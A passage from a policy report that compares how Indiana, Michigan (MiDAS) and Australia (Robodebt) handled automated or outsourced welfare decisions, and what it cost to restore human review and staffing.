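| Maintenance, overtime, leases, consultants and similar costs | $22.5 million | Yes, up to a cap |
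| 48 eligibility staff and 50 managers | $36.5 million | No |

The total is about $216 million, roughly half of the $437 million that the state had paid IBM. The contract capped IBM's liability for direct losses at $125 million, so the state had to cover the remaining $91 million or so itself, before legal fees.

Dependence accounts for somewhere between $44 million and $147 million of these costs. The lower figure is the $44.4 million for the subcontracts and the handover, which is the clearest cost of dependence. The higher figure adds the $103 million, which is harder to classify. The state needed the companies immediately, which may have raised their prices, but it was also asking them for different work. In a partial dissent in 2019, Justice Slaughter argued that the hybrid was simply a more expensive system, with more staff and office space than IBM had agreed to provide. Neither figure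 includes the equipment, which was useful to the state. IBM's lawyer said in 2013 that the state was still using it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State, IBM contest $62 million award for canceled welfare contract*.

An agency that saves money by giving up staff may have to pay for their replacements itself, even if it wins in court against the supplier. Riley's 2018 Court of Appeals ruling in *Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp. v. State* upheld the refusal to charge the new staff's salaries to IBM. The state had hired the 48 eligibility staff in spring 2009, while it was still trying to rescue IBM's system, and had not shown that IBM's breach caused the expense. It created the 50 management posts after the contract ended, and the court held that charging IBM for them would make the company pay to return the state to its old staffing levels.

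Dependence made Indiana's reversal expensive but did not prevent it. The state had several advantages:

- State employees had kept the legal authority to decide claims.
- Thirty-three counties had never switched to IBM's system.
- The state kept the software that managed the flow of work.
- It was still using an older eligibility system, ICES, when it began to replace it in 2019, according to a bulletin from IHCP (2019), the state's health coverage programmes. If ICES held the main case records throughout, the state never needed IBM's permission to read them.

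An agency whose supplier held the only usable records might have had to keep paying for a system it wanted to leave.

### Texas and the staff who left early

Texas had already tried the model that Indiana adopted. In 2005 it hired a group led by the consulting firm Accenture to handle welfare applications and planned to cut state jobs as the group took over the work. Many employees left before the cuts took effect, and the state had to try to keep the rest. It ended the contract in 2007.

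Zach Main, who ran Indiana's welfare eligibility division, told Government Technology that Texas "thought they could replace seasoned caseworkers with $8-per-hour people off the street". By contrast, he said, Indiana's caseworkers averaged more than ten years' experience, and the state had required IBM to offer them jobs. Main was defending his own programme, and Indiana's caseworkers had also begun to leave early. But because of the job offers, Indiana could reach many of its former caseworkers through one company when it ended its contract, while Texas had to win back people who had left one by one or train replacements.

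An agency can become dependent on a supplier before the supplier's system works, because employees who expect to lose their jobs start looking for others as soon as they hear of the plan. Cancelling the contract does not bring them back. Texas could have protected itself by delaying the announcement of job cuts until the new system had handled a full year's applications, or by paying experienced staff to stay until then.

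### Terms that would have made leaving cheaper

Indiana's contract required IBM to help with a handover for up to 12 months and to let the state take over IBM's subcontracts. An IBM vice-president testified that the company did not usually let customers take over subcontracts and had agreed at Indiana's request. Without that term, the state would have had to negotiate with each subcontractor from scratch while applications kept arriving.

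The term also required the state to pay $10 million for the ACS subcontract and $5 million for each of the others, though it used these subcontracts for only about a month while it negotiated new ones. The state called the fees a penalty, but Vaidik described them as the price of a valuable right. She pointed out that the state could have avoided them by keeping IBM on for the handover period while it looked for other contractors. That would have saved $40 million but might have left applicants with the failing service for up to another year.

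A contract that let the state take over subcontracts for free would have been better for it when the contract ended, but probably more expensive to sign. Slaughter warned that after the 2019 ruling, suppliers might refuse to work for the state or charge extra for the risk. If easier exit terms had added 1% to the $1.3 billion price, they would have cost $13 million. If they had saved the full $44.4 million on an early exit, they would have been worth buying if the chance of leaving early was above about 30%. The state would have had to estimate that chance in 2006, when it expected the system to work.

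Owning all the code and data would probably have helped Indiana less than it would help the imaginary benefits office. Indiana already had the workflow software and was paying mainly for people and companies, whereas the office's adjudicators cannot record a different decision until somebody changes the screen. Even if it owned the code, the office would need programmers who understood it or a second company willing to learn it.

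Keeping the 1,500 caseworkers on the state's payroll would have reduced Indiana's dependence the most. The state could then have moved them back to county offices on its own authority, with much less need for ACS. But it would have given up some of the savings it hoped for, and IBM might not have accepted responsibility for results that depended on another employer's staff. As a cheaper compromise, the state could have negotiated a right to rehire transferred caseworkers on their old terms if the contract ended early. Some would have refused, but the state could have made the offer without their employer's consent.

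## Michigan: human fraud review after the MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency laid off about a third of its staff in 2012, and a year later it automated its decisions about who had committed fraud. In Indiana, by contrast, many former caseworkers were still working for a contractor when the state's outsourcing failed.

### The layoffs of 2012

In August 2012 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had about 1,200 workers, according to WNMU-FM's *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). It dismissed 177 part-time temporary workers at the end of that month and prepared to lay off 255 permanent employees on 1 October. CBS News (2012) reported that the 432 layoffs would leave about 800 people and save $35 million a year. The agency had hired the temporary workers to deal with the recession, but the permanent employees were about a quarter of its regular workforce.

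The agency blamed a loss of federal funding, which depends largely on how many claims a state handles. Weekly claims had fallen from more than 500,000 in early 2009 to 187,000, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). About half of all states faced similar cuts. But Michigan officials also said that technology and online services would streamline the work. Bridge Magazine later wrote that the computer system had in essence replaced people.

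The agency was already planning to automate when it made the cut. A March 2011 state law had funded software to detect unemployment fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency began developing its new system that year and wanted it to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

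The fall in claims is enough to explain the layoffs. Claims had dropped by more than 60% and staff by about a third, and the part of the new system that handled claims did not start running until a year later. The agency therefore seems more likely to have cut staff because it had less work than because software had taken over. The software may have mattered more afterwards, by making rehiring seem unnecessary. By April 2013 the agency had called back none of the people it laid off, according to DeSantis (2013) in *Employers*, and it expected the new system to help it monitor claims from that autumn.

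The layoffs also weakened the agency's fraud work before any software took it over. The agency's director told state senators that twenty of the people who left had mainly attended hearings (Michigan Public, *Michigan agency defends handling of unemployment fraud*, 2013). The agency then told staff to skip fraud hearings unless at least $15,000 was at stake. In one case, a judge ordered a former hospital employee to repay almost $3,000 but threw out penalties of up to $12,000 because nobody from the agency had come to argue for them. After senators objected, the director withdrew the instruction. The agency promised to send a fraud adjudicator to every hearing with $3,500 or more at stake, and planned to reorganise its remaining staff to make time for this.

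### What MiDAS decided alone

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $47 million and began handling claims on 1 October 2013. It replaced a system that required human discretion. In its tender, the state asked for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The court was ruling in a lawsuit that five claimants brought against agency officials and two suppliers. Fast Enterprises built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and helped write the tender.

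An earlier ruling in the same case, the *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS could take a case from suspected fraud to a penalty.

1. MiDAS compared a claimant's benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer had not listed wages week by week, MiDAS divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks.
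2. If the claimant then appeared to have earned wages while drawing benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire by post or to the claimant's online account. Because it reviewed claims from the previous six years, many recipients no longer had any reason to check that account.
3. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked "I needed the money" as a reason for having felt entitled to benefits, even if the claimant also denied giving false information.
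4. MiDAS demanded repayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it began to seize tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the claimant's wages.

Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014. According to a lawsuit described by Bridge Magazine, he earned $9,407.13 that quarter before the layoff and nothing after it. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, his pay was about $724 a week, so he seemed to have worked in every week he claimed benefits. The agency told him he owed nearly $13,000 and took his tax refund of about $8,500. It returned the money in the summer of 2015.

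Michigan recorded 7,164 fraud cases in 2013, 23,385 in 2014 and 25,472 in 2015, according to a University of Michigan analysis of federal data that Bridge Magazine published. The 2015 total was 2.4 times the 10,535 cases in 2012, before the layoffs took full effect. The usual comparison with 2013 gives 3.6 times, which overstates the increase because 2013 was a low year. Some of the additional cases also concerned benefits that people had received years earlier.

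### Returning the decision to staff

In August 2015 the agency's director ordered an end to automatic fraud decisions, after employees warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Claimants had also sued the agency that April. The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, but from then on only trained staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In January 2017 the governor signed a law that made human verification compulsory, The Washington Times (2017) reported.

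The agency could switch to human review so quickly partly because it could accuse fewer people. In 2018 it opened 4,506 cases for investigation and imposed $36,756 in fraud penalties in those cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Performance Audit Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), its response to a state audit. MiDAS had charged a single claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, a $28,380 penalty. The agency may have counted cases differently in 2018, but the penalties suggest that it accused far fewer people once staff had to make the decision. The totals don't show how much of the drop came from fewer false accusations and how much from real fraud that nobody had time to pursue.

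People MiDAS had already accused waited much longer for a person to look at their cases. Jason Doss, a Ford worker, was still losing about $200 of his pay each week in early 2017, nearly two years after the deductions began. On 11 January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting these debts unless staff had reviewed and confirmed each finding. The state had 45 days to comply.

The agency began its review in 2016 with more than 20,000 cases that MiDAS had decided automatically, and found 93% of them wrong. It finished the rest in August 2017. In all, staff reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). They reversed 85% of the 40,195 automated findings and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The review covered only findings that nobody had appealed.

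The agency owed $20.8 million in refunds. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended, a state court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Staff reviewed 14,454 cases between January and early May 2017, or about 3,600 a month, nearly twice the monthly number of fraud cases in 2014. But many of these cases needed little judgment. For example, reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire. The pace is therefore a poor guide to how fast the same people could have investigated new cases properly.

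### Why a person often reached the same wrong answer

The 44% reversal rate is harder to explain than the 85% rate, because an investigator had handled those cases. Employees could decide these cases themselves, but they used the same decision trees as MiDAS, and claimants had received the same questionnaire. CSG had also recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they considered the finding too harsh.

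By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that involved staff, and it published its reasons.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over the quarter | 72% |
| Staff reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| An appeals office had returned the case | 0.5% |

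Even an investigator with 20 years' experience would have made most of these mistakes if the agency's rules treated averaged wages as proof. The cases with no overpayment look most like errors a careful person could have caught from the file. More time would have helped in cases where a later conversation with the claimant changed the result.

Adding a person to a faulty process does little to improve it if that person has to rely on the same evidence and follow the same rules. If Michigan had rehired everyone it laid off in 2012, it would have had more investigators applying the same decision trees. The decisions improved after the federal Department of Labor banned the use of averaged wages and the state agency stopped treating a claimant's failure to respond as fraud.

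People handled almost every step of Michelle Davison's case. An employee opened it in October 2014, and the agency mailed a questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. In December she called to give a new address, a homeless shelter, but nobody resent the questionnaire. The agency found her guilty of fraud in January 2015. An examiner later swore that he had made the decision himself and that his manager had approved it. Davison won a late appeal in May 2017, after the agency had reviewed her case again.

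MiDAS usually decided the cases in which claimants had not replied, and reviewers reversed all of those that rested on silence alone. The cases that reached an investigator probably contained more evidence to begin with, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not mean that investigators halved the error rate. A reversal also did not prove that the claimant was innocent. Reviewers cancelled findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency said were often difficult to get.

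It is unclear which cases MiDAS decided alone. The agency's review attributed 64% of the findings to MiDAS alone, but the agency elsewhere estimated that only 14.8% of fraud determinations from the same period might have been automatic. Hyon Pak's case suggests how the figures could differ so much. An employee typed Pak's answers to an old questionnaire into MiDAS and opened a fraud investigation. About four hours later, the computer changed the case's status from awaiting a decision to closed, yet an examiner swore that she had decided it. The case could count as automatic or human, depending on which step is used to classify it.

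### Decisions the agency could not re-create

Staff and appeal judges also needed records from the 30-year-old mainframe that MiDAS had replaced. In May 2015 a supervisor in the state's appeals office sent one case back to the agency because the agency's decision, made on the old system two years earlier, was "unable to be re-created for purposes of scheduling a hearing". Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes this and similar cases. Angelica Haney appealed because the agency had left her two dependents out of its calculation. A judge who heard her case in 2014 learned that the agency could not locate its original decision because the decision predated MiDAS.

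CSG reported in May 2014 that documents supporting old cases of undeclared earnings were often no longer available. By September, cases from the old system made up a third of the agency's workload. New documents could also go missing, because staff scanned claimants' faxed answers into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read. In January 2015 a judge cleared a man whose answer had ended up there.

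These problems would have obstructed human review no matter how many adjudicators the unemployment agency had. They seem to have come from moving data between systems rather than from procedures lapsing through disuse. The number of cases affected is unknown because the agency would not confirm that there had been a problem. When the newspaper asked in 2017, a spokesman replied that most of the agency's leaders had since changed.

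Automatic decisions may also have created work for people outside the agency. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports a backlog, apparently of appeals, that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, while MiDAS was still deciding fraud. If those were appeals, the state had moved some human work from adjudicators to judges, who saw each case only after the claimant had received a bill.

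### An empty Investigations Division

Michigan lost its fraud investigators again in 2020, this time because of a surge in claims rather than software. At the peak of the pandemic, the agency received 77 times as many weekly claims as usual. On 28 March it moved its entire Investigations Division to other work, including claims processing. A few investigators returned on 22 May, and consultants from Deloitte joined them in July. The agency fully restored the division in January 2021 and added 30 people on limited-term contracts.

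During the nine-month delay, the agency needed the investigators for other work. They were still on staff and had been doing fraud review until March, so lost skills and the time needed to train replacements can't explain much of the delay. An office that cuts posts faces the same problem if claims surge while it is rebuilding, because any trained person it could use as a reviewer could also be paying claims.

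The lack of investigators cost Michigan money, but it is hard to say how much. An outside report estimated that the state paid $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion on claims filed from March to October 2020 that probably came from impostors. But from 5 April to 19 May, a programming error allowed first payments to go out before the fraud-detection software had checked the claims. Investigators might have noticed the pattern sooner, but they could not have examined millions of claims by hand.

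The backlog lasted for years. One check compares claimants with lists of recent hires. Nearly half of the cases it produced during the period the state auditor examined were still open at the end of 2022, and these were 316 days old on average. The agency pointed out that the law gave it three years to decide them. New cases were also arriving faster. By the time of its response in December 2023, the agency had opened 30,938 investigations that year, nearly seven times as many as in all of 2018.

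The agency met this demand mainly with temporary staff. By late 2023 it had nearly 50 limited-term employees in the fraud division, on contracts due to run until at least June 2024. A federal grant of $2.6 million paid for 30 more, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA awarded $2.6 million federal grant to fight fraud* (2023). The grant also had to pay for a new reporting tool, so it provided at most $87,000 a post. Temporary posts suited the old identity-theft cases better than the new fraud cases, whose volume the agency described as persistently high.

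### The agency's complaint about its supplier

In its 2023 response to the auditor, the agency said changes were difficult because of "an aging system and vendor dependence". MiDAS could handle only some kinds of fraud on claims under the federal pandemic programmes. For other kinds, such as submitting false documents to qualify for pandemic assistance, staff could not use it to record a fraud finding or impose the legally required penalty. Adjudicators in the imaginary benefits office had the opposite problem, since they could not record that a claimant was innocent.

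The agency asked for this change in June 2022 and was still waiting for it in December 2023. By then the request was in legal review, so the supplier was not responsible for all of the delay. When a court ordered the agency to stop collecting certain debts, its staff, the state's technology department and the supplier's developers spent most of a year on the changes, which affected 1.8 million claimants. The agency had an obvious reason to blame its technology, because it was responding to an auditor's criticism. But it had also decided to replace MiDAS entirely, an expensive step that suggests the problems were real.

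### The replacement, MiUI

In April 2023 the agency announced a ten-year contract with Deloitte, worth an estimated $78 million, and expected the new system to be fully working in two years (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023). The tax side of the system, now called MiUI, opened in February 2026. The benefits side opened on 9 November 2026, about a year and a half later than originally planned (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026).

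To make the change, the agency closed its website, telephone lines and local offices from the afternoon of 2 November until the morning of 9 November, according to *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon* (Briscoe, 2026). It let people certify for the missed weeks afterwards but warned that some payments might be late. The closure suggests that the agency considered a week's pause more practical than serving the public by hand, although a planned closure doesn't show what staff could do in an emergency.

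The agency transferred current and past account information to MiUI, so people with existing claims did not have to apply again, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). It also promised to individually review any certification that seemed late because of the change, and expected to excuse most of them. Under MiDAS, missing a questionnaire deadline had been enough for an automatic finding of fraud.

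State officials want MiUI to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. This could keep adjudicators practiced at difficult decisions. But people can no longer file new claims by telephone, and the agency has permanently closed the automated telephone line they used to certify, so a website outage now disrupts more of the service.

The agency will also still depend on a supplier, Deloitte, which had already provided staff for its fraud work in 2020 and written an early report on the agency's failures in the pandemic. The contract announcement promised "significant programming flexibility", but how much that helps will depend on whether the agency's own staff can change a form or a rule without hiring Deloitte to do it.

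### Which of the five reasons Michigan supports

The evidence most directly supports vendor dependence as an obstacle, because the agency explicitly complained about it. This dependence slowed changes to MiDAS, but the director still ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

The evidence on whether the agency could return to manual review is mixed. Missing records prevented some appeals from going ahead, but staff had never lost the legal authority to decide. Throughout this period, state law required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts, and the federal court observed that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative.

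Funding determined how many people the agency employed in 2012 and was the reason so many of its later reviewers were temporary. It is less clear that a lower budget baseline kept the agency from restoring permanent posts, since there is no sign that it asked for them and was refused. The state was also collecting large sums from the people it accused, and its fund for unemployment penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

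There is little evidence of a training lag. The agency found enough trained people to take over fraud decisions in 2015, and many of the 30 reviewers it hired with the federal grant had worked there before. The agency may have rehired them to avoid a long training period, but it did not publish how long newcomers took to learn the job.

Michigan offers no good evidence of skill atrophy. MiDAS made fraud decisions for only 22 months, and employees continued to decide some cases throughout. According to Bridge Magazine, agency employees told a University of Michigan law professor in 2014 that there was a problem with the computer's decisions and that they were making no progress inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that his advice was not followed. These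 people could still tell a bad fraud finding from a good one, but they could not get the agency to act until August 2015.

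## Australia: human review after Robodebt

Robodebt, the Australian scheme that demanded money back from welfare recipients, mostly pursued cases that officials had never had time to open. In Michigan, by contrast, employees had been deciding fraud cases before MiDAS took over most of them. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence about staffing cuts, but it offers a good deal of evidence about returning human judgment to decisions that software has been making.

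### What compliance officers used to do

The Department of Human Services, since replaced by Services Australia, paid welfare benefits under the name Centrelink. Every year it compared the earnings recipients reported with those their employers reported to the tax office. It then gave compliance officers the roughly 20,000 files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. These details come from the overview of a royal commission, a public inquiry into Robodebt in 2022 and 2023, as reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

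An officer checked the file and then contacted the recipient to see whether the difference had a simple explanation. If it did not, the officer used legal powers to make the employer supply more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after that.

The department had far more mismatches than its officers could examine. According to a November 2014 email quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), 260,000 people had mismatches for the 2013–14 financial year, and the department had the staff to review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases. The royal commission's figure for reviews was lower, but either way the department left nearly nine in ten cases unexamined.

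Leaving the unreviewed mismatches alone may have been sensible. A mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and the royal commission thought officers had probably found most of the overpaid money in the files they had already reviewed.

### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn in each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered whatever period the employer had stated, which could be a whole financial year. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain any difference between the tax office's figures and the income they had reported. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total equally among the fortnights in the period.

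Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the financial year, then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| | Working (13 fortnights) | Out of work (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
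| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None | A$150 |

She appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. Although she owes nothing, she receives a demand for A$6,435, which includes the 10% penalty that the department could add.

A compliance officer would have found the mistake by asking the employer when she had worked. Exact dates from the employer would also have prevented it, but employers had to tell the tax office only the financial year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. MiDAS had made the same kind of error in Michigan, but it spread wages over only 13 weeks.

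Recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Many never received the request, because the department wrote to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact.

The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. Its officers had been reviewing 20,000 cases a year, a rate at which the work would have taken 43 years. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

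*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

### Whether Robodebt cut any posts

The government meant to take officers out of the process. The royal commission found that the predicted savings depended on handling most cases entirely online, with as little human involvement as possible and preferably none. The government deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

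The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mainly by recovering benefits it believed it had overpaid rather than by spending less on wages. Canada's Phoenix pay system, by contrast, was supposed to save money by employing fewer pay advisers.

The department wanted to carry out more reviews without hiring more officers, and Robodebt's saving on staff came from that avoided hiring. If an officer could complete five reviews a week for 46 weeks a year, completing 20,000 reviews in a year would take about 87 officers. Completing all 866,857 over the four years officials had in mind would have taken about 940.

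Officials also intended to keep some reviewers. According to the November 2014 email, the highest-risk cases would still go through the old manual process, and the new method would reach people outside that group. These documents show that the department removed a human step from most of its new cases, but not that it dismissed the officers who had performed that step.

Nadine Flood, national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, told a Senate committee in March 2017 that successive budget cuts, including the efficiency dividend, had eliminated 5,000 of the department's jobs, according to Crikey (2017). She argued that the department had removed human oversight of the debt notices to save money. The royal commission's findings support her claim about the motive. But the 5,000 jobs were spread across a department with many other functions, and Flood attributed their loss to general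 budget cuts. If she was right, the staff shortage encouraged the automation rather than resulting from it.

### Staff who saw the problem

Australia had people who could recognise a false debt. On 31 October 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, began seeking advice on the averaging proposal. A week later a colleague replied that the proposal was not consistent with the law and could produce incorrect debts, and that it was unclear how an official could validly decide a debt that way. An in-house lawyer raised similar doubts in December. The proposal that cabinet's budget committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging.

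The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. It cleared four other people.

Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals from recipients, also recognised the error and set debts aside because an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department looked for other evidence in those cases, as the tribunal directed, but went on averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

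The tribunal members were competent and had the authority to overturn a debt, but their reviews had almost no effect on anyone except the recipients who appealed. Even with more members to hear more appeals, the tribunal could not have made the department abandon a method it was determined to keep.

Review inside the department was weaker. Luke Baker, an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the royal commission that staff were not trained to review debts based on averaging, according to The Qldr's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. He said the debt team had previously supplied material explaining each debt, but this was missing under Robodebt. He had the authority to review a debt but lacked the information he needed to judge it. Even a highly skilled officer would have struggled without that information, so the problem was closer to a lapsed manual fallback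 than to skill atrophy.

Human involvement was not enough to prevent false debts either. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and its first version was manual, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. Staff still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. As in Michigan, people who followed the faulty rule reached the same wrong answers as the software.

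### Temporary workers for a failing website

Robodebt soon needed many more people than its designers had planned. Recipients had trouble uploading documents, the website sometimes went down, and compliance officers struggled with the system too. The royal commission called the online component an "abject failure". The department had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to cope with enquiries.

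In 2017 Centrelink planned to use up to 1,000 labour-hire workers to recover debts and check that recipients were following the rules (The Guardian, *Centrelink to use 1,000 labour-hire staff to help recover welfare debts*, 2017). The department described the arrangement as temporary. At the pace of five reviews a week assumed earlier, 1,000 trained officers could have examined about 230,000 files a year by the old method. The department evidently could find workers quickly when it wanted them, but it used them to keep the scheme running.

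The Community and Public Sector Union's *APS Capability* alleges a further motive for the hiring. It says that the agency used insecure workers when permanent staff told it that Robodebt was unlawful. The union campaigns for permanent jobs, so it has an interest in this account, and the failure of the website is enough to explain the hiring. But workers who depend on contract renewal may well be less willing than permanent officers to challenge a debt.

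### Ending the debts without reviewing them

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. About two months earlier, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Shortly after the announcement, the Federal Court declared the same in a case the government had agreed to settle.

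Almost five years had passed since the first internal legal advice. In August 2018 the Department of Social Services had also received a law firm's draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but it never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it. The government could have stopped raising these debts at any time without hiring anyone, so a shortage of reviewers does not explain the delay.

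Michigan had its staff review old fraud findings case by case, but Australia announced in May 2020 that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging and cancel any amounts still unpaid. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion.

Reviewing those 381,000 people's debts by the old method would have taken 19 years at 20,000 a year. The government appears to have chosen refunds because the Solicitor-General had advised that it was bound to lose a class action claim for the money. The decision also removed the largest task for which it would have needed human reviewers.

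The blanket refund also returned money to recipients who really had been overpaid. But the department could not have identified them without obtaining old payslips, and the royal commission doubted that many of the debts had been worth pursuing. An agency can choose this remedy only when it is the one demanding money, so refunds would not help the imaginary benefits office decide the 20,000 new claims it receives each week.

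Once averaging alone was no longer enough, the department needed evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight. It could return to slow manual reviews or use better data. Australian employers now report wages to the tax office every payday through a system called Single Touch Payroll, and Services Australia receives some of this information. With payday records, the department could have cleared the woman in the example without an officer phoning her employer. Some cases still need a person, since an employer can report a wrong figure, but payday records reduce their number.

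### The 3,000 new posts

In November 2023 the government announced 3,000 additional staff for Services Australia. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible, said they would help return humans to Centrelink and prevent schemes like Robodebt from happening again, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staff boost after robodebt royal commission* (2023). He said they would also shorten phone waits and speed up the payment of claims.

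Neither of those tasks is debt review, though answering the telephone matters to it. Robodebt's designers made it hard for recipients to reach an officer, and someone who gets through may be able to correct a wrong figure before it becomes a debt. Shorter waits would therefore restore part of what the scheme removed, but they would not show whether the person answering has the pay records, training and authority to cancel a debt.

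The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, more support from social workers, consultation with front-line staff and a possible training college inside Services Australia. It did not recommend a specific number of reviewers. Most of the other recommendations concern legal advice, cabinet procedure, data matching and outside oversight. This emphasis fits the evidence that officials concealed or ignored the legal problem for years while people around them pointed it out.

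The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) gives the position a year after the new posts were announced. The government had finished its work on consulting front-line staff and collecting their feedback. It listed these as still under way:

- more face-to-face support
- more social workers
- a comprehensive policy on recovering debts
- a consistent legal framework for automated decisions
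- a body to monitor and audit those decisions

The government can reasonably claim to have repaired much of the damage. It repaid the money, stopped relying on averages and added staff to a service that people had found hard to reach. It also obtained outside legal advice that the tax office and Services Australia now exchange data lawfully. New proposals to cabinet must indicate whether they need a change in the law, which would have made Robodebt's flaw harder to hide. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the reforms to budget procedure and to dealings with the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent a repeat of the misconduct it had found.

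The evidence on staffing is less complete. The Community and Public Sector Union counts 7,000 permanent jobs cut at Services Australia since 2013. Even if all 3,000 new posts announced by the government were permanent and additional, they would replace fewer than half of the jobs cut. Both figures cover the whole agency and don't separate out the staff who can examine a disputed debt.

### A new discretion that nobody used

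A 2022 change in the law is a more direct test of whether Australia could restore human judgment to an automated decision. It concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss appointments, do not apply for enough jobs or break other conditions of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and officers at Services Australia decide on the most serious penalties. A large computer system has run most of the process since it began in 2018.

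A job seeker who misses a requirement without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters a "Penalty Zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' and the third cancels the payment. The person then gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. At 2025 rates, four weeks of the main unemployment payment was worth A$1,430 to A$1,673 for most people.

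Until April 2022, the law required an officer who found no reasonable excuse for the third failure to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances. For example, if a man overslept and missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, an officer could reject his excuse and still decide that losing four weeks' income was too severe.

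The software was not changed, so it still cancelled a payment as soon as an officer judged the person's excuse inadequate and recorded the failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their payments this way between April 2022 and July 2024, and concludes that the cancellations were unlawful.

In each of these cases, a human officer answered only the question about the excuse, though the officer's involvement could easily have led an outsider to believe that the process already included human review. The Ombudsman found that the system restricted officers' use of their new discretion and that officers never considered whether to cancel. Courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion that a law creates, but in these cases neither a person nor a program exercised the discretion over whether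 to cancel.

### Why the system did not change

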